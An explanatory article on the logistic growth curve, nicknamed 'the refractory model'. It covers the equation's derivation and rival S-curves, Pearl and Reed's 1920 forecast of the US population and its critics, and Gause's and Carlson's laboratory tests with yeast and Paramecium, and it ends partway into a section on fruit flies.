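# The logistic growth curve in population ecology and technology forecasting, and why it was called "the refractory model"

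## The logistic equation, its relatives and the name "refractory model"

The logistic curve describes growth toward a limit. A quantity that follows it grows almost exponentially at first, grows fastest when it reaches half the limit, and then slows as it nears the limit, so its graph over time is S-shaped. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the formula for the curve in 1838 to describe human populations. The American biologist Raymond Pearl revived it in 1920, and it became one of the founding equations of population ecology, the study of how the numbers of animals and plants change. Economists and engineers later fitted the same curve to the adoption of technologies, from hybrid corn to solar panels, hoping to forecast how far and how fast each would spread.

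Many formulas give graphs of this general shape, commonly called S-curves. Two S-curves can fit the same past record almost equally well and still give very different forecasts. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis on forecasting energy technologies, makes this point about the logistic and its best-known rival, the Gompertz curve. The two differ in how growth slows down.

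"The refractory model" is another name for the logistic curve, not a separate equation. The historian of science Sharon Kingsland used the phrase in the title of a 1982 article, "The Refractory Model: The Logistic Curve and the History of Population Ecology". A refractory person is stubborn or unmanageable. Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2015) also lists senses for diseases that resist treatment and for bricks or clays that withstand high temperatures, and traces the word to the Latin verb *refragari*, "to oppose". The adjective suits the logistic curve because, as Kingsland recounted, the curve stayed in use through decades of criticism. The name does not refer to the refractory period of a nerve cell, the short pause after the cell fires.

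### From exponential growth to the logistic equation

Let Y be the size of the growing quantity at time t: the number of people in a country, say, or of tractors on its farms. Its absolute growth rate, written dY/dt, is the amount it gains per unit of time. Its relative growth rate is that gain divided by Y, like the interest rate on a savings account. Growth is exponential when the relative growth rate stays constant at some value r:

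dY/dt = rY

The solution is Y(t) = Y₀e^(rt), where Y₀ is the size at time zero. The quantity doubles every ln 2/r units of time, or about 0.69/r, and the equation has no term that slows this growth. With r = 0.3 per year it doubles every 2.3 years, so a quantity that starts at 1 reaches about 20 after ten years, 403 after twenty and 8,103 after thirty.

The simplest brake makes every added unit lower the relative growth rate by the same small amount, α:

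(1/Y) dY/dt = r − αY

Growth now stops when αY has become as large as r, which happens at Y = r/α. That level is the ceiling, K. Putting r/K in place of α gives the equation in its most familiar form:

dY/dt = rY(1 − Y/K)

The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling K that is still unused. When Y is 1% of K, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is very nearly exponential. When Y is 90% of K, the relative growth rate has fallen to a tenth of r. When Y is above K, the bracket is negative and Y shrinks back towards K.

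The initial growth rate, r, is the relative growth rate of a quantity still far below its ceiling, and K is the level at which growth ends. Ecologists call K the carrying capacity, while writers on technology tend to call it the saturation level. K equals r/α, so it changes when r changes, although both names suggest something fixed in the outside world, such as a supply of food or a number of possible customers. If a disease halves r but leaves α, the effect of crowding, unchanged, K halves too, even though the food supply is the same. *Why not teach ecology using the simpler Verhulst form*, a short teaching page, argues for keeping α explicit. According to the page, Verhulst used the α form, Pearl and the Russian biologist Georgii Gause popularized the one with K, and biologists began to equate K with carrying capacity only after the Second World War. In *The struggle for existence*, Mallet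 goes further and argues that the notion of carrying capacity has obscured the links between population growth and evolution.

*Competition between species* (Ayala, Gilpin and Ehrenfeld, 1973), a study of fruit flies in laboratory bottles, lists the main things the equation omits for a biological population: the organisms' age, sex and genetic differences, and any delay between crowding and its effect. In the equation, growth at any moment depends only on the present value of Y. The ceiling is also constant, which is a strong assumption for a country that is still acquiring territory or a technology that is still getting cheaper.

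### Solving the equation

The first step puts everything that contains Y on one side:

dY / [Y(1 − Y/K)] = r dt

The fraction on the left splits into two simpler ones, because 1/[Y(1 − Y/K)] equals 1/Y + 1/(K − Y). Integrating both sides then gives

ln Y − ln(K − Y) = rt + C

where C is a constant that depends on the starting size. The two logarithms combine into one, and taking exponentials removes it:

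Y/(K − Y) = e^(rt + C)

It remains to solve for Y. Writing the constant as C = −rt₀ gives the logistic curve in its usual form:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The new constant t₀ shifts the curve along the time axis without changing its shape. At t = t₀ the exponential equals 1, so Y is K/2. If Y starts at Y₀, then t₀ = ln[(K − Y₀)/Y₀]/r.

The earlier example started at 1 with r = 0.3 per year. With a ceiling of 100 added, the logistic quantity reaches 4.3 after five years, compared with 4.5 for unlimited growth. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide that gap. The figures are 16.9 and 20.1 after ten years, and 80 and 403 after twenty. After thirty years, the logistic quantity has almost stopped growing, at 98.8.

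The logistic curve's absolute growth is fastest at its inflection point. The growth rate, rY − rY²/K, is a parabola in Y that is zero at Y = 0 and Y = K and peaks midway, at Y = K/2, where the quantity gains rK/4 per unit of time. In the example, the peak comes after 15.3 years, at 7.5 units a year. The curve is symmetric about this point, so the distance left to K at any interval after t₀ equals the distance covered from zero by the same interval before t₀. Anyone who fits a logistic curve therefore assumes that the slowdown will mirror the take-off.

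A convenient measure of speed is the time the quantity takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. During that climb, the ratio Y/(K − Y) rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Since the ratio grows exponentially at rate r, the climb takes (ln 81)/r, or about 4.4/r. With r = 0.3 per year, that is 14.6 years, whatever the ceiling.

### The logit transform

One line of the solution is useful in its own right. With the constant written as −rt₀, it reads

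ln[Y/(K − Y)] = r(t − t₀)

The left-hand side is the logit transform of Y, and the right-hand side is a straight line in time. Anyone who knows K can transform each observation, plot the results against the date and fit a straight line to them. The line has slope r and crosses zero at t₀. Technology forecasters call this the Fisher–Pry transform, after two researchers who used it to study how new technologies replace old ones.

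The logit plots as a straight line against time only if the assumed ceiling, K, is correct. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and a forecaster assumes 200. The quantity takes as long to grow from 10 to 50 as from 50 to 90, and with the true ceiling the logit rises by 2.20 in each period. With the assumed ceiling it rises by 1.85 and then by only 0.90, so the line bends downwards. If the forecaster instead assumes 95, which is too low, the rises are 2.25 and 2.79, and the line bends upwards. The error is hard to detect early in the growth. Between Y = 1 and Y = 10 the logit rises by 2.40 with the true ceiling and by 2.35 with the doubled one, and few real records are clean enough to distinguish those two numbers.

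The transform also stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 51% of the ceiling moves the logit by 0.04, while a rise from 98% to 99% moves it by 0.70. Small measurement errors near the floor or ceiling therefore become large on the plot. Wagenvoort works out the reverse case, in which random scatter of constant size on the logit scale becomes scatter in Y that is widest at half the ceiling and vanishes at both ends. Fitting a straight line to logits therefore involves an assumption about the noise as well as the curve.

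### The Bertalanffy–Richards family

The logistic brake is a straight line: the tenth unit and the ninetieth lower the relative growth rate equally. There is no general reason why they should. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which biologists first used for the growth of fish and other animals, adds an exponent:

dY/dt = rY[1 − (Y/K)^β]

The exponent β is the shape parameter. When β = 1, the equation reduces to the logistic. A smaller β makes growth slow earlier, and a larger β delays the slowdown until the quantity is close to its ceiling. At half the ceiling, the relative growth rate is 37% of r when β = 2/3, 50% when β = 1, and 75% when β = 2.

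This equation needs no new method of solution. Let Z stand for (Y/K)^β. Differentiating Z and substituting gives dZ/dt = βrZ(1 − Z), which is a logistic equation with a ceiling of 1 and an initial growth rate of βr. Turning Z back into Y gives

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−βr(t − t₀)))^(1/β)

To find the inflection point, differentiate the growth rate with respect to Y and set the result to zero. The growth rate peaks where (1 + β)(Y/K)^β = 1, that is, at

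Y = K(1 + β)^(−1/β)

For β = 1, the inflection point is at 50% of the ceiling. For β = 2/3, the value that Wagenvoort adopts for technologies, it is at about 46.5%, and for β = 2 it is at about 58%.

The constant t₀ marks the inflection point only when β = 1, the logistic case. In general, the inflection comes at t₀ − ln β/(βr). At t = t₀ the Bertalanffy–Richards curve is at 2^(−1/β) of its ceiling, which is one half only if β = 1. With β = 2/3 and r = 0.3 per year, the quantity is at 35% of its ceiling at t₀ and its growth keeps accelerating for another two years. Wagenvoort gives this rule in one chapter but, in an earlier one, calls t₀ the inflection point for every β. A forecaster who makes the same mistake will predict peak growth too early when β is below 1 and too late when it is above 1.

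Ecologists call the same equation the theta-logistic because they write its exponent as θ. Ayala and colleagues arrived at it through experiments, while comparing eleven models of competition between two species of fruit fly. Most of these extended the standard model, which takes the logistic equation for each species and adds a term for the other. One of the two models that best accounted for their counts raised the population to a power θ. With only one species, it reduces to the Bertalanffy–Richards equation with θ in place of β. They point out that the exponent removes two restrictions of logistic theory: an added individual need not lower the growth rate by a constant amount, and growth need not be fastest at K/2.

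### The Gompertz curve

Benjamin Gompertz introduced the curve that bears his name in 1825, in work on human mortality. It lies at the edge of the Bertalanffy–Richards family, where β shrinks to zero. Simply setting β = 0 does not work, because (Y/K)^0 equals 1, the bracket vanishes and nothing grows. The initial growth rate has to rise as β falls. Replace r by c/β, with c a fixed number, and the equation becomes

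dY/dt = cY · [1 − (Y/K)^β]/β

As β approaches zero, the fraction at the end approaches ln(K/Y), which leaves

dY/dt = cY ln(K/Y)

This is easy to solve, because the quantity ln(K/Y) simply decays exponentially at rate c. The result is

Y(t) = K exp(−e^(−c(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ does mark the inflection point, where the curve reaches K/e, or about 37% of the ceiling. The curve is lopsided because growth speeds up until that point and slows down over the remaining 63%.

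The larger difference from the logistic is at the start. The relative growth rate of a Gompertz curve is ce^(−c(t − t₀)), which falls by the same proportion in every unit of time and rises without limit when traced backwards. The curve therefore has no exponential phase and no initial growth rate, and c measures how quickly the relative growth rate falls. Wagenvoort's formulas use the same letter for c and the logistic's r, but r is the initial relative growth rate, so fitted values of the two are not comparable.

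The Gompertz curve can also be transformed into a straight line. Plotting −ln[ln(K/Y)] against time gives a line of slope c, so a forecaster with a long record and a known ceiling can try both transforms and see which plot is straighter. More general equations include one with two further exponents, quoted by Wagenvoort, and the Bass model from marketing research, which separates buyers who act on their own from buyers who copy others. Each extra parameter makes a past record easier to fit but must also be estimated from the data.

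### The curves side by side

The curves' shapes can be compared fairly if they all have the same ceiling and the same 10%-to-90% time. That time is about 4.39/r for a logistic curve and 3.08/c for a Gompertz curve. If it is twenty years, the logistic curve needs r = 0.220 per year, the Gompertz curve needs c = 0.154, and the Bertalanffy–Richards curve with β = 2/3 needs r = 0.293. Wagenvoort uses rates in the same proportions (0.749, 0.526 and 1) for a similar comparison. The table gives Y as a percentage of the ceiling.

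| Years after reaching 10% | Logistic (β = 1) | Bertalanffy–Richards (β = 2/3) | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.002 |
| −5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 27.4 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 53.6 | 61.1 |
| 15 | 75 | 76.7 | 79.6 |
| 20 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 25 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| 30 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 97.8 |

Between 10% and 90% of the ceiling, the logistic and Gompertz curves are never much more than 11 percentage points apart, and their maximum growth rates are close, at 5.5 and 5.7 points a year. The Gompertz reaches its maximum rate sooner, 5.4 years after the 10% mark instead of ten, and approaches the ceiling more slowly past 90%. The largest proportional difference is at the top of the table, ten years before the 10% mark, when the logistic is already at 1.2% of its ceiling and the Gompertz is almost 600 times lower.

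Forecasters often have data from only those early years. Suppose a technology has gone from 0.7% to 10% of its ceiling in five years, as in the Gompertz column, and the ceiling is known exactly. A Gompertz curve through those two points reaches 34.5% five years later, while a logistic curve through them reaches 64%.

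## The population of the United States: the forecast of 1920

The earliest logistic forecasts faced the same difficulty of short records and an unknown ceiling. Pierre-François Verhulst (1804–1849) came to the subject through Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician who had taught him mathematics. Quetelet held that obstacles resist a population's growth in proportion to the square of the speed at which it tends to grow, as air resists a moving body. He asked Verhulst to test the idea. According to *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population* (Delmas, 2004), Verhulst treated Quetelet's rule as one hypothesis among several. In his 1838 note, he started from exponential growth, subtracted an unknown braking term and tried four forms for it: multiples of Y², Y³, Y⁴ and log Y. All four gave similar results, so he kept the simplest, Y², which makes the equation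 logistic.

In a memoir of 1845 Verhulst named the curve "logistique" and fitted it to Belgium by making it pass exactly through the populations of 1815, 1830 and 1845. The ceiling came out at 6.6 million. It would hold, he wrote, only if the country's laws and customs did not change appreciably. A second memoir, published in 1847, raised the ceiling to 9.4 million, but the new curve was no longer logistic. Verhulst now supposed that a population grows exponentially until good land becomes scarce, at some size b, and that the brake then depends on the surplus as a share of the total:

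(1/Y) dY/dt = r − k(Y − b)/Y

Here k sets the strength of the brake. Multiplying by Y gives dY/dt = kb − (k − r)Y, so the yearly gain in people is largest when the brake comes on and then shrinks steadily.

Belgium's population has passed both of Verhulst's ceilings. It was 9.58 million by 1967, according to the encyclopedia entry *Verhulst, Pierre-François*, and is now close to 12 million. In *The origins and development of the logit model*, Cramer (2003) calls the second ceiling a much better estimate than the first. Cramer is right, but Verhulst got the second estimate by abandoning the logistic curve, which he had named. Camille Peney later repeated the calculation for a textbook with more recent population figures and got 13.7 million, more than twice the ceiling of 1845.

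Verhulst wrote in his 1845 memoir that the law of population was unknown, because nobody knew the true form of the check on growth. He left the law to be discovered through a long series of future observations.

### Rediscovery and the paper of 1920

Verhulst's papers had little influence, and other scientists reached the same equation in other ways. Chemists used it to describe autocatalytic reactions, in which the product speeds up its own formation while the raw material runs out. Cramer traces that use back to the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's work in 1883. In 1908 the biochemist Thorburn Brailsford Robertson proposed an autocatalytic curve for the growth of organisms. He later believed he had found the substance responsible, and patented it.

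Raymond Pearl and the mathematician Lowell Reed, both at Johns Hopkins University, published their version of the curve in 1920. They knew the chemical curve but not Verhulst's work, which Pearl first acknowledged a year or two later. The British statistician Udny Yule brought the name "logistic" back into use in 1925.

Pearl and Reed began by noting that officials needed a population figure for every year to calculate birth and death rates, but the census supplied one only every ten years. Census offices filled the gaps by assuming that the population grew by a constant number or a constant percentage. A better curve would help, but Pearl and Reed warned that fitting a curve to past counts could not by itself demonstrate the law behind them. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints the passage along with their attempt to supply such a law. They proposed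 that in a limited area the rate of increase is proportional to the product of the existing population, Y, and the "still unutilized potentialities of population support", the unused part of K. They counted migration as part of this process, since they held that settlers in a thinly populated country have large families, urge friends to join them and attract strangers by their prosperity.

They also listed six conditions that any equation for a population in a fixed area should meet. The curve should rise from zero to a ceiling without a break, be level only at its infinitely distant ends, and have one inflection point, bending upwards before it and downwards after it. The Gompertz curve also meets all six conditions. The logistic is distinguished by its assumption that the growth rate per person is proportional to unused capacity, and the main support for that was the analogy with autocatalysis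 and the fit to the census. The United States was also an odd example of a fixed area, since its territory more than tripled between 1790 and 1853.

### A ceiling from three census counts

Pearl and Reed used the same kind of fit as Verhulst, passing the curve exactly through three equally spaced counts. They chose 1790, 1850 and 1910, when the census found 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million people. The arithmetic becomes easy once the logistic curve is turned upside down:

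1/Y = 1/K + Ae^(−rt)

The reciprocal of the population is a constant plus a term that decays exponentially, with A fixed by the starting size. Counting t from 1790, the three reciprocals are 0.25452, 0.04312 and 0.01087. Subtracting each from the one before removes the unknown 1/K and leaves 0.21140 and 0.03225. The later difference is 0.1525 times the earlier one, and this ratio must equal e^(−60r), because the counts are sixty years apart. Hence

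r = −ln(0.1525)/60 ≈ 0.0313 a year

The earlier difference equals A(1 − 0.1525), so A is about 0.24945. Subtracting A from the reciprocal of the 1790 population leaves 1/K ≈ 0.00507, so K is about 197.3 million.

The curve matches the three chosen counts because it was fitted to them. It also comes within about 3.3% of each of the ten other counts between 1800 and 1900, which is impressive for an equation with three constants. The ceiling is much less secure than the fit, because 1/K is the difference between two numbers about fifty times its size. The same calculation would have given a ceiling of 216 million if the 1910 count had been 3% higher, and 181 million if it had been 3% lower.

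The inflection point of the fitted curve falls in 1914, at half the ceiling, or 98.6 million people. Pearl and Reed used only counts from before that date, so they had no observations of the second half of the curve, in which growth slows towards the ceiling. They derived that half entirely from the symmetry of the logistic.

### The forecast and the later counts

Extended to 2020, the curve gives 190 million people. The 2020 census counted 331 million, about 74% more. Only about 2 million of those people lived in Alaska and Hawaii, which the original counts left out. The population had passed the supposed ceiling by 1970, when the census counted 203 million.

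For twenty years, however, the forecast looked excellent. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared it with three new censuses. The curve was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. The table compares those forecasts with what other rules would have given. The Bertalanffy–Richards and Gompertz curves pass through the same three counts as the logistic, and the straight line repeats the increase of 1900–1910, about 16 million, in every later decade. All figures are in millions.

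| | Ceiling | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census count | – | 105.7 | 122.8 | 131.4 | 331 |
| Logistic | 197 | 107.4 | 122.4 | 136.3 | 190 |
| Bertalanffy–Richards (β = 2/3) | 298 | 109.1 | 127.2 | 145.5 | 257 |
| Gompertz | 10,866 | 112.1 | 135.4 | 162.4 | 542 |
| Straight line | none | 107.9 | 123.9 | 139.9 | 268 |

The logistic was the best of the four in all three early tests, but the straight line, which has no ceiling, did almost as well. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so between 1910 and 1930 the forecast was little more than a steady gain of about 15 million people a decade. The counts of 1920 and 1930 could confirm that gain, but not that growth would stop at 197 million. In 1920 the Bertalanffy–Richards curve was less than 2 million above the logistic, although its ceiling was 100 million higher.

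Some of the success was also luck. The population grew by 13.7 million in the 1910s, against 15.4 million on the curve, and by 17.1 million in the 1920s, against 15.0 million. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the forecast for 1930 came very close. In the 1930s the population grew by only 8.6 million, against 13.9 million on the curve.

### Pearl's law and the new curve

Pearl wanted a real law of population growth, not just a convenient formula. In 1920 he and Reed wrote that such a law should give at least a rough idea of the population a thousand years ahead, provided no "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances" intervened. Over the next two decades Pearl and his collaborators fitted the curve to populations ranging from fruit flies to the people of French North Africa, and to the growth of cantaloupes.

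The proviso became a rule for what to do when the curve failed. Pearl and colleagues explained in 1940 that a population should stay on its logistic curve only while there is no serious change in the climatic, geological, biological, economic or social conditions of its growth. If evidence of a substantial change appeared, they would calculate a new curve. They were unsure whether the 1940 count was such evidence. They thought the curve's 3.7% error might be about as large as the error in the count itself, and that only the 1950 census would show whether the gap was temporary.

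They calculated a new curve anyway, partly to keep their earlier promise. Fitted to all sixteen counts from 1790 to 1940, it had a ceiling of 184 million and an initial growth rate about 3% higher than before. The typical error over the whole record fell from 1.37 million to 0.88 million. They declined to say which curve would forecast better and hoped to settle the matter in 1950. Pearl died on 17 November 1940, five days before the article appeared.

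The 1950 census counted 150.7 million people. The original curve had predicted 148.7 million and the refitted curve 143.8 million. The refitted curve matched past data more closely, but its forecast was less accurate because the slow growth of the 1930s had made the population appear close to its ceiling.

It is reasonable to expect a country's growth to change when its circumstances do, but Pearl and colleagues gave no way to recognize such a change except by the forecast's failure, which seriously weakens the rule as a defence of a law. In the two decades before the First World War, about a third of the country's growth came from net migration, according to *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Congress imposed strict immigration quotas in 1921 and 1924. That was surely a substantial change in the conditions of growth, yet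 Pearl and colleagues found no evidence of one in the 1930 count, because the count was close to the curve. They could therefore treat a good forecast as support for the law and always attribute a bad one to changed conditions. To test the law, they would have had to state in advance which changes mattered and how large a miss would count against it.

### Objections from statisticians

Yule, a lifelong friend of Pearl, admired the work but had reservations. In his 1925 address to the Royal Statistical Society, which Shulman also reprints, he noted that the curve's symmetry limits its generality and that only experience could show how often real populations grow symmetrically. Pearl and Reed responded by discussing more general equations. They rejected a modification by the Swiss mathematician Louis-Gustave Du Pasquier as unjustified and usually incorrect but, as Cramer observes, gave no reasons.

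Yule also supplied a test that needs no estimate of the ceiling. On a logistic curve the percentage growth rate falls continuously from the start, so a population whose percentage growth keeps rising is not on a single logistic curve. The United States later failed this test when its growth rate rose from about 0.7% a year in the 1930s to 1.4% in the 1940s and 1.7% in the 1950s. Yule explained such cases by suggesting that a population may pass from one logistic cycle to another, for instance when a farming country industrializes. This makes successive curves more plausible but leaves open when the next cycle will begin.

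The statistician Ronald Fisher objected to the data Pearl used. Commenting on a paper by Pearl at the World Population Conference in Geneva in 1927, he spoke of the "failure of the logistic". In the remarks Delmas quotes, Fisher thought the curve admirable for filling gaps between counts, and even for short forecasts, if nothing else was known. But for human populations, the census also records people's ages. Two countries with equal totals and equal past growth can have very different futures if one has many girls and young women and the other few, since they will bear most of the next generation's children. Fisher considered it foolish to discard that information, and said that the British figures led to very different conclusions from the logistic curve's. Pearl's 1940 article still used only census totals.

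Fisher's point holds, but demographers can't tell from people's ages how many children they will choose to have. They have to guess, and some guesses have been poor. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, cite a 1951 United Nations estimate that the world's population in 1980 would be between 2.98 and 3.64 billion. The actual figure was 4.45 billion.

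### Ceilings that technology moves

Marchetti and colleagues, who set out to revive the logistic, explained its poor record with human populations. Most animals live in a niche of roughly constant size, so a constant ceiling K suits them. But people keep inventing ways to get more out of the same land, and each major invention can raise the ceiling before the population has reached the old one. Quetelet had similarly remarked in 1835 that machinery and trade had let England's means of subsistence grow unusually fast.

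Marchetti and colleagues added logistic curves together to represent a moving ceiling. For England they used one curve with a ceiling of 5 million, which they linked to medieval technology, and another that adds 48 million in the industrial era. For Japan, the first curve levels off at 33 million under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept most Western technology out, and the second starts after the country opened to that technology in the 1860s and adds 103 million. The ceiling rose about tenfold in England and fourfold in Japan.

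The sums fit the past well but have been poor forecasts. England's two curves level off at 53 million, but the 2021 census counted 56.5 million. Japan's level off at 136 million, but its population peaked at about 128 million around 2010 and has been shrinking since, which a sum of rising logistic curves cannot reproduce.

For the United States, Marchetti and colleagues used four overlapping curves tied to long waves of economic growth and drew a larger logistic through their midpoints. This larger curve levels off at about 390 million around 2100, nearly twice Pearl and Reed's ceiling. They acknowledged that other combinations fitted equally well and that the method did not predict what would come next. Each curve has three constants, so four curves need twelve, and the country had held only 21 censuses by 1990. A forecaster who may add a curve whenever growth picks up can fit almost any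 rising record, much as Pearl could by starting afresh.

Marchetti and colleagues trusted the logistic more for some components of population change. Life expectancy at birth in Norway, for example, followed a logistic rise from 45 years towards a limit of 84. They found no comparable rule for predicting fertility, so they could not say whether the human population would keep growing or slowly shrink. Some forecasters still assume a single population ceiling. *A non-singular fractional-order logistic growth model with multi-scaling effects*, a 2023 paper, estimates one for Bangladesh from census figures for 1974–2022 and forecasts the population to 2080.

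For most of history, a constant ceiling was the wrong model for the world's population. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, report that the human population passed every ceiling that Pearl and others predicted for it. They plotted its relative growth rate against its size, which should give a falling straight line if growth is logistic. Until the 1960s the line rose instead, meaning that the percentage growth rate increased as the population grew. They attribute this to agriculture and to the larger number of specialists and inventors in a larger society.

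Extrapolating that pattern led to the opposite error. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve in which the world's population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they put in their paper's title. By the mid-2020s the actual figure was a little over 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen later showed that an equation with a ceiling could reproduce the same runaway growth if the ceiling rose faster than the population.

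Since the mid-1960s, the relative growth rate has fallen roughly linearly with increasing population, as the logistic equation requires. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* places the start of the decline at about 1966. Verhulst wrote about the scarcity of good land, but the cause here seems to be different. Lehman and colleagues emphasize falling child mortality, new contraceptives, and women's education and paid work, which lead people to have fewer children even where food is plentiful.

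## Yeast, flies and wild animals: tests of the logistic law

The logistic equation assumes a constant population ceiling, and a laboratory culture comes much closer to that condition than a country does. The culture's volume is fixed, nothing migrates in or out, and the population reaches its ceiling in hours or days instead of centuries. Experimenters can also change the food or crowding, which they can't do with a country, and check whether growth responds as the equation predicts.

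### Carlson's yeast and the rival curves

In 1913 T. Carlson published hourly measurements of the growth of a laboratory yeast culture. The amount of yeast rose from 9.6 units at the start to 661.8 after eighteen hours. A University of Arizona teaching page, *Data Set for CHAPTER 2*, reproduces all nineteen values. Pearl later analysed Carlson's work. *Assessing Population Growth* (Brunner, 2014), a handout for biology students, describes Carlson's experiments as the starting point, "for better or worse", of much that ecologists know about population growth.

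A logistic curve with K = 665, r = 0.5355 per hour and t₀ = 7.82 hours fits the yeast measurements to within 7.3 units, about 1% of the ceiling. The relative growth rate also falls almost linearly as the amount of yeast increases. It averaged 0.53 per hour over the first three hours, 0.31 between hours seven and eight, when the yeast was near half its ceiling, and 0.06 between hours eleven and twelve, when it was at about 87%. The logistic curve gives 0.52, 0.29 and 0.07 for the same periods.

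The probability theorist William Feller thought that fits like this proved little about biology. In *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* (1940), he argued that other S-curves fit the same data as well as the logistic does. If formulas with different assumptions all fit the data, the fit cannot show which assumption is true.

Carlson's yeast data partly support this. The logistic curve's root-mean-square error, or typical miss, is 3.6 units, compared with about 5 for a Bertalanffy–Richards curve with β = 2/3 and about 6 for the cumulative normal curve, which is the running area under a bell curve. All three errors are below 1% of the ceiling and hard to see on a graph, even though the normal curve depends only on time and includes no crowding or other biology. The Gompertz curve does clearly worse, at about 14.5. The logistic fits best of the four, but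 its lead over the next two is a few units in several hundred, in a single culture.

The statistician Charles Winsor had been similarly cautious in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, where he saw no particular reason to expect the Gompertz curve to fit a wider range of data than any other S-curve with three constants. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process*, the logistic curve closely fit the population of the United States from 1790 to 1920 even though its assumptions plainly failed there, and fits of this kind wrongly gave it the standing of a universal law.

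### What stops yeast from growing

To get past Feller's objection, biologists had to study what slows population growth. Georgii Gause, in Moscow, made the best-known attempt. His teacher, Vladimir Alpatov, had worked in Pearl's laboratory from 1927 to 1929, and Gause hoped to work there too. Egerton, in *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 55*, recounts that the Rockefeller Foundation refused Gause a fellowship in 1932, when he was 22, and that he planned a book of experiments to improve his chances. The book, *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), became a classic of ecology.

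Gause accepted that an equation derived from a fitted curve is only a description. He wanted to identify the cause of the slowdown in growth separately and check whether it agreed with the equation. For yeast, he could build on experiments by the American biologist Oscar Richards, who had left one culture alone and given another fresh medium every three hours. The undisturbed culture followed an S-curve while the other kept growing exponentially, so the slowdown came from changes in the medium rather than a limit within the cells.

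The yeast stopped growing even though plenty of sugar remained. Richards attributed this to alcohol, which yeast produces as waste when it has little oxygen. Under the microscope, the cells were still budding, but each new bud died as soon as it separated. When he added 1.2% alcohol at the start, the culture reached only 65% of the normal ceiling. Klem used a different medium and found no effect below 3% alcohol. Gause repeated the test in his own medium and agreed with Richards, since even 1% lowered the ceiling considerably.

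He then compared two kinds of yeast, *Saccharomyces* and *Schizosaccharomyces*. Grown separately with almost no oxygen, they levelled off at 13.0 and 5.8 units of volume, but *Schizosaccharomyces* made more than twice as much alcohol per unit of yeast. Multiplying each ceiling by the alcohol made per unit gives nearly equal concentrations, 1.47% and 1.43%, as expected if alcohol limited their growth. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because Gause measured the alcohol independently of the growth curve.

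However, it does not establish that the brake on growth increases in a straight line with population. Gause found that alcohol accumulated roughly in proportion to the yeast, so a brake proportional to alcohol would also be roughly proportional to the population. But his tests with added alcohol measured the final size of the population, not how much each extra bit of alcohol slowed its growth. His yeast curves were also slightly asymmetric, rising steeply and then approaching the ceiling more gently. He thought the asymmetry was small enough to ignore in a first approximation.

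The equation also could not predict the ceiling, K. When Gause let a little more air into the cultures in 1932, K rose from 6.25 to 9.80 units for *Saccharomyces* and from 3.0 to 6.9 for *Schizosaccharomyces*, and r rose too. He gave up on a universal equation that would forecast the final population under any conditions. He thought theories of growth should cover only periods in which the same factor stays in control, a much more modest claim than Pearl's law.

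### Gause's Paramecium

Gause also worked with *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria. He put five animals into each tube with half a cubic centimetre of medium and counted them daily for six days. The average counts levelled off around the fourth day and were close to a logistic curve with K = 375 and r = 2.309 per day. At that rate, an uncrowded population doubles about every seven hours.

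The curve fits less well at the start than later on. Gause put five animals in each tube, but his own constants give a starting value of about two. A logistic curve starting at five would reach 45 animals after one day, while his fitted curve reaches only 20. The animals seem to have multiplied more slowly at first than the equation predicts, perhaps because they needed time to adjust to the new tube.

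In these early experiments Gause did not renew the medium, and after a period at their maximum number the animals began to die off. The logistic curve does not include this decline. Gause thought it had different causes from growth and saw no reason to look for one equation that covered both.

His later design held the food supply steady. He fed the animals a measured dose of a single species of bacterium, in a salt solution where the bacteria could not multiply, and replaced the liquid every day. Every other day he also washed out the remaining waste. He kept the temperature at 26 °C and, in the final experiments, also controlled the acidity. He removed a tenth of each culture daily for counting, so the populations levelled off where growth just replaced that loss, somewhat below the maximum an undisturbed population would reach.

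This design let Gause test directly what sets K. When he doubled the bacteria, the plateau of *P. caudatum* rose from 64 to 137 units of volume, and that of a smaller relative, *P. aurelia*, rose from 105 to 195. Both plateaus roughly doubled, so food seems to have set the ceiling, although each figure is an average from only two tubes. Under similar conditions, the population of a third species, *Stylonychia pustulata*, rose to a peak and then fell to a lower level, even though some bacteria were left uneaten at the end of each day. Gause suspected that its waste products caused the decline. The logistic equation cannot describe this overshoot, because a logistic curve that starts below its ceiling never passes it.

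The ceiling, K, was proportional to food in one experiment and depended on alcohol and oxygen in another. In both, K summarizes whatever limited growth under those conditions. Royama (2021), in *Logistic Law of Population Growth*, goes further, describing the classical curve as an empirical law without a theoretical basis and calling it misleading to read K, as is usual, as an environment's carrying capacity.

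### Fruit flies and water fleas

Yeast and *Paramecium* suit the logistic equation because they reproduce by budding or dividing and have almost no juvenile stage. Insects are a harder case. Pearl kept fruit flies in half-pint milk bottles, counted them over time and found that their numbers followed a logistic curve. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Raymond Pearl 99 an editorial* records that he readily admitted fruit flies are not human beings, and adds that "no infallible law emerged".

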